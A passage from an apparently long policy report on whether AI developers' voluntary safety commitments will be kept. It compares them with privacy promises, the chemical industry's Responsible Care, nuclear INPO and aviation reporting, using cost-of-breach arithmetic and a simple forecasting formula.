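| FINRA-style body | The industry jointly | Models before release, possibly company records | Not settled | Discipline or expulsion, if the law allows it |
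| "Trust but verify" under SB 53 | The state, for its own checks | Published documents and confidential incident reports | Frameworks and model reports, but only totals for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |

The accord's auditors have the weakest formal position of the five, although they are the only ones all six signatories have promised to hire. The companies could strengthen that position without a new law by publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the work and a summary of the findings.

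Better access would not by itself make a company act on what an auditor finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her list includes common measurement standards, a way to tell the right outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix the problem. Developers have already had many findings to act on, and Casper and colleagues found no specific public response to most of the significant ones.

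## Why promises hold or fail, and whether the privacy record carries over to AI

An auditor can tell a company that it has broken a promise, but the company still decides whether to act. The simplest theory is that a company keeps a promise when it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. By that reasoning, privacy promises often failed because companies had much to gain and little to lose by breaking them, and legal penalties alone give AI developers even less reason to keep theirs. Staff, competitors and the threat of regulation also influence the decision. The chemical industry ran a large voluntary programme without penalties, and its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Nuclear operators seem to have done much better, but a regulator and an insurer backed their scheme.

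### Counting the costs

A company that cares only about money keeps a promise if

C < p × (F + R)

C is the cost of keeping the promise, including any revenue the company gives up. On the other side, p is the chance that somebody detects a breach, F is the penalty, and R is the business, investment and staff that the company loses when the breach becomes known.

Twitter's use of security phone numbers for advertising is a rough example. This calculation assumes that the practice brought in $130 million, or 1% of Twitter's advertising revenue over six years, and that the company expected a one-in-three chance of detection. If detected, it expected a $150 million fine and $60 million in lost business. The expected loss is a third of $210 million, or $70 million, so breaking the promise leaves the company $60 million better off. The company would expect to lose money by breaking the promise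 only if the chance of detection exceeded 62%.

For a first deception, which usually carries no FTC fine, the expected loss falls to $20 million. Delay also makes a fine cheaper. Twitter paid nine years after the breach began, and a company that can earn 8% a year on its money needs to set aside about $75 million today to pay $150 million in nine years.

Suppose an AI developer with OpenAI's recent revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter, or about $74 million a day, has promised a safety test that would delay a new model by three weeks. If the model would raise revenue by 5%, the delay would cost about $77 million. Under SB 53 the fine for skipping the test is at most $1 million, so with an even chance of detection the expected fine is at most $500,000, less than 1% of the cost of the delay. The expected fine would exceed that cost only if the state could prove more than 150 separate violations.

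Damage to the developer's reputation could easily make up the difference. With the same chance of detection, the developer would wait if a known breach cost it more than about $153 million in lost business, or 0.6% of its yearly revenue. A loss of that size is plausible, since a bank that lets the developer's AI agents work on its network might cancel its contract after learning that the developer had skipped a safety test. Whether the developer keeps its promise therefore depends almost entirely on how customers, investors and staff would react to a breach, and they can react only if they hear about it.

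### Staff, rivals and the threat of regulation

Some employees want their company to keep its promises whether or not doing so benefits the company. They can resign over a breach or tell journalists about it, as former OpenAI staff did over the missing computing power. This makes a breach more damaging to the company and more likely to be detected. But staff who object do not always prevail. Facebook's employees noticed excessive data sharing in 2013, and some of it continued until 2018.

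Competition makes promises harder to keep. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025) describes AI developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off if everyone were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners while the others don't. RAND likewise writes that competitive pressure raises questions about whether self-regulation is adequate for AI security.

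The situation may be slightly more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, because a delay can cost less when rivals also wait. Suppose the three-week delay above costs the developer $77 million if rivals release their models in the meantime, but only $20 million if they wait too, because customers have nowhere better to go. If the expected cost of a breach is $50 million, the developer does best by keeping its promise if its rivals keep theirs, and by breaking it if they don't. In a true prisoner's dilemma, it would gain from breaking the promise in either case.

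Each developer's expectations of the others therefore matter a great deal. This is the best defence of the clauses that let OpenAI and Google DeepMind relax their safeguards if competitors do not have similar ones. The drawback is that a developer that reads these clauses learns that its rivals may not hold back.

The threat of regulation can make a company keep a promise even when its rivals don't. Suppose a detected breach would raise the chance of a strict new law by five percentage points, and the law would cost the developer $2 billion. The threat then adds $100 million to the developer's expected loss from a detected breach. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected cost of a breach rises from $50 million to $100 million, which is more than the $77 million cost of waiting while its rivals don't. Wildeford notes that the threat works only if governments and the public are paying attention.

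He also points out that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. If most developers adopt a safety practice voluntarily, a company that skips it may be easier to sue after an accident.

The developer in this example ignores what the new law would cost its competitors. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. Companies therefore have a reason to police one another, which is the usual argument for industry self-regulation.

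### Responsible Care: an industry scheme without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made every member adopt it. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

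AI safety frameworks have much the same design.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested two opposing predictions. Peer pressure and shared know-how might lead members to pollute less, or heavy polluters might join for the good name and change little. The researchers used the reports on toxic emissions that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996:

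1. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and compared this with what it reported.
3. They combined the results for all of a company's plants.
4. They compared how quickly members and other companies improved from year to year.

The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies, and they then improved more slowly. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members.

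King and Lenox also ran a stricter test, which relied on companies that joined or left during the period, and found no statistically significant effect. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of their research, that few plants had changed status and that companies might have joined because they found pollution especially hard to cut. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but this does not make its Louisiana plant cleaner.

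Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used this method in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. The estimate would be wrong if a company's plants learn from one another, because the New Jersey clean-up might then reduce pollution in Louisiana too.

The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

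One explanation, based on the cost model, is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If the same holds for AI, developers will probably be better at keeping promises that protect their own systems and customers than promises that protect strangers.

The chemical industry made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but this seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. King was more positive about the reforms in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*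 (Tuck School of Business), writing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic chemicals. The two later studies deserve more weight because they measured emissions and accidents directly. They suggest that the White House accord may also change little, since it too relies on outside auditors without penalties.

Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others after the programme began. King also reported that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public concern. A voluntary scheme can therefore reduce the damage that bad conduct does to members' reputations without improving the conduct, which leaves members with less reason to keep their promises. The AI accord could have the same effect if the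 public takes the signatures as proof of safety.

### Nuclear power and aviation: schemes with a regulator behind them

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks inspecting each site. Many inspectors came from other utilities, but never from the one being inspected. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

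INPO's president revealed all the grades to the 26 chief executives in private, and an executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A grade of 5 triggered a shutdown. The utilities' joint insurer charged less for well-graded plants, and its board would have considered dropping any utility that left INPO. INPO also told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems at particular plants.

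The pressure worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO inspectors reported serious safety problems from 1984. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO's complaints led the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several of the owner's executives lost their jobs.

Emergency shutdowns fell significantly over INPO's first three decades, though stricter federal rules may also have contributed. Critics have questioned INPO's independence because the industry funds it.

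Nuclear operators also had a financial interest in one another's safety. In a commentary on AI insurance, Reddy explains that US law makes all of them contribute if one has a major accident. Safety can also save an operator money directly, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

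Airlines have had similar success with voluntary reporting. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it confidentially to NASA, the US space agency. The aviation regulator, the FAA, grants immunity to people who do. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, the programme has received almost 580,000 reports. AI developers have no comparable system for near misses.

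The risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while airlines and the government worked together on voluntary safety measures. In a document published by NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, the FAA credits the fall to those measures together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the 83% does not measure the effect of voluntary action alone. FAA inspectors also check whether airlines have considered the risks identified by the joint airline and government team, and can increase their surveillance of an airline that has not, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. The Flight Safety Foundation says the FAA reserves enforcement for organisations that won't or can't meet basic standards.

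Voluntary schemes have failed badly without such a regulator. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites a US programme, begun in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

INPO may now be losing some of its influence. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, though several others said they might join later. The NRC was also planning fewer inspections, partly because its chairman considered the industry's safety culture very strong. If that culture depends on the regulator, cutting inspections could weaken it.

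### Is AI more like the internet or nuclear power?

Linda Griffin, a vice president at Mozilla, argued in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023) that AI companies were repeating a failure already seen on the internet, where private companies had spent decades ignoring rules they wrote for themselves. She expected the first White House AI commitments to fail too, because they had no penalties or watchdog. She also warned that the promise to report on models needed clearer language. The later dispute over Google's late Gemini report supported this warning.

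Griffin did not name any broken promises, but the advertising industry's treatment of Do Not Track supports her. Her prediction was still too sweeping, because OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some burdensome promises even though no legal penalty forced them to.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and argue that industry-led schemes can make good use of AI companies' expertise and resources. They address their recommendations to national regulators as well as industry groups, so they do not propose leaving safety to the companies.

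The two arguments are compatible because they concern different conditions. King and Lenox note that INPO had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC could punish a bad operator. Leading AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely and do not need a licence to operate. It is also harder to agree on what to inspect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about what makes an aircraft safe. For now, AI developers are more like the chemical companies in 1990 than like nuclear operators.

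### Comparing privacy and AI point by point

| Point | Privacy promises | AI safety promises | Should AI promises hold better or worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of conduct | Outsiders can record what apps and websites send | Outsiders can see documents, but seldom tests or security | Better for publishing, worse for internal work |
| Number of companies | Many thousands | About twenty, with six in the accord | Better |
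| Who is harmed | Mostly the company's own users | Often people who never used the product | Worse |
| Size of harm | Usually small for each person | Possibly catastrophic | Unclear |
| Speed of change | Apps change often, but the basic promises last | New models and revised policies within months | Worse |
| Insiders' motives | Revenue often depends on using data | Some staff care strongly about safety | Better |
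| Overlap of companies | Google, Meta and Microsoft | The same three, plus newer developers | Slightly worse for Google and Meta |

Visibility probably matters most, because customers and regulators can't respond to a broken promise they don't know about. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many AI developers disclose too little about their testing and safeguards for outsiders to verify their safety claims.

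Having fewer companies makes monitoring easier, because journalists and researchers pay more attention to each one. It also makes each company's conduct matter more to its rivals, whose safety policies may depend on that conduct.

A larger potential harm should give a company more financial reason to be careful, but only until the harm exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so a disaster that costs the world $5 trillion is no worse for its shareholders than one that costs $500 billion. Its managers may still care about the difference for moral reasons. Wildeford gives an example of learning from failure: Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapsed there in 1911 and killed 78 people. AI companies cannot count on learning this way, because an AI disaster might be too large to leave a second chance.

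Rapid change in AI gives companies honest reasons to revise their promises, but also more chances to weaken them. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. A breach can also do its damage before anyone finds it, because a developer that skips a test may have replaced the model by the time an investigator finds out.

The motives of insiders are the best reason to expect more from AI companies than the privacy record suggests. Anthropic reported missed testing deadlines that no outsider could have found, and OpenAI may have paused training in August 2026 partly to keep its researchers. But this advantage could shrink as the companies grow, especially if the most worried employees resign. Employees who own shares would also lose money from a long delay.

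The records of individual companies do not show that a bad privacy record predicts bad conduct on AI. Google and Meta both have poor privacy records and have weakened AI safety pledges, but OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened theirs too. In the nine costly cases examined earlier, Google kept neither of its two promises, while OpenAI and Anthropic largely kept three of seven, but nine cases are far too few to establish a pattern. Microsoft adds even less evidence, because its best-known privacy failure rate comes from a disputed cookie test and it did not sign the 2026 accord.

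### How much weight to give the privacy record

A simple calculation shows how the privacy record could feed into a forecast. The inputs are invented. Suppose a forecaster starts by expecting 30% of AI promises to fail, which is close to the share of websites that promised to honour Global Privacy Control but set no fewer advertising cookies. The forecaster then follows ten AI promises and sees six of them fail. The new estimate is

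(w × s + f) / (w + n)

Here s is the starting estimate, n is the number of AI promises tracked, f is the number of those that failed, and the weight w is the number of AI cases the forecaster thinks the privacy record is worth. If s is 30%, w is 10, and 6 of 10 tracked promises failed, the new estimate is (10 × 0.3 + 6) / (10 + 10), or 45%.

| Weight of the privacy record | Start at 30%, six of ten fail | Start at 5%, six of ten fail | Start at 30%, two of ten fail |
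|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2 cases) | 55% | 51% | 22% |
| Medium (10 cases) | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| High (50 cases) | 35% | 14% | 28% |

The 5% in the middle column is close to the share of apps that sent data their developers had denied sending. Starting from 5% rather than 30% hardly changes the forecast at low weight. At high weight, the ten AI cases have much less influence, and the forecast is 14% when starting from 5% and 35% when starting from 30%.

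The formula treats all failures alike, but the privacy and AI failure rates measure different things. A website fails if its cookies do not decrease after an opt-out, while an AI promise might fail because a report is late or the company rewrites its policy. The formula also assumes that the AI cases are independent. If four companies made all ten promises, one company's decision could affect several results. Counting the ten cases as five, with three failures, lowers the medium-weight estimate from 45% to 40%.

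Giving the privacy record a low weight makes most sense for promises to publish documents, because researchers can count AI companies' failures to publish directly, as METR did when it counted published safety frameworks. For promises about internal testing and security, there are too few AI results to replace the privacy record. But the rates measured for privacy promises come mostly from conduct that outsiders could observe, so even a forecaster who gives them a high weight would have little basis for an exact number.
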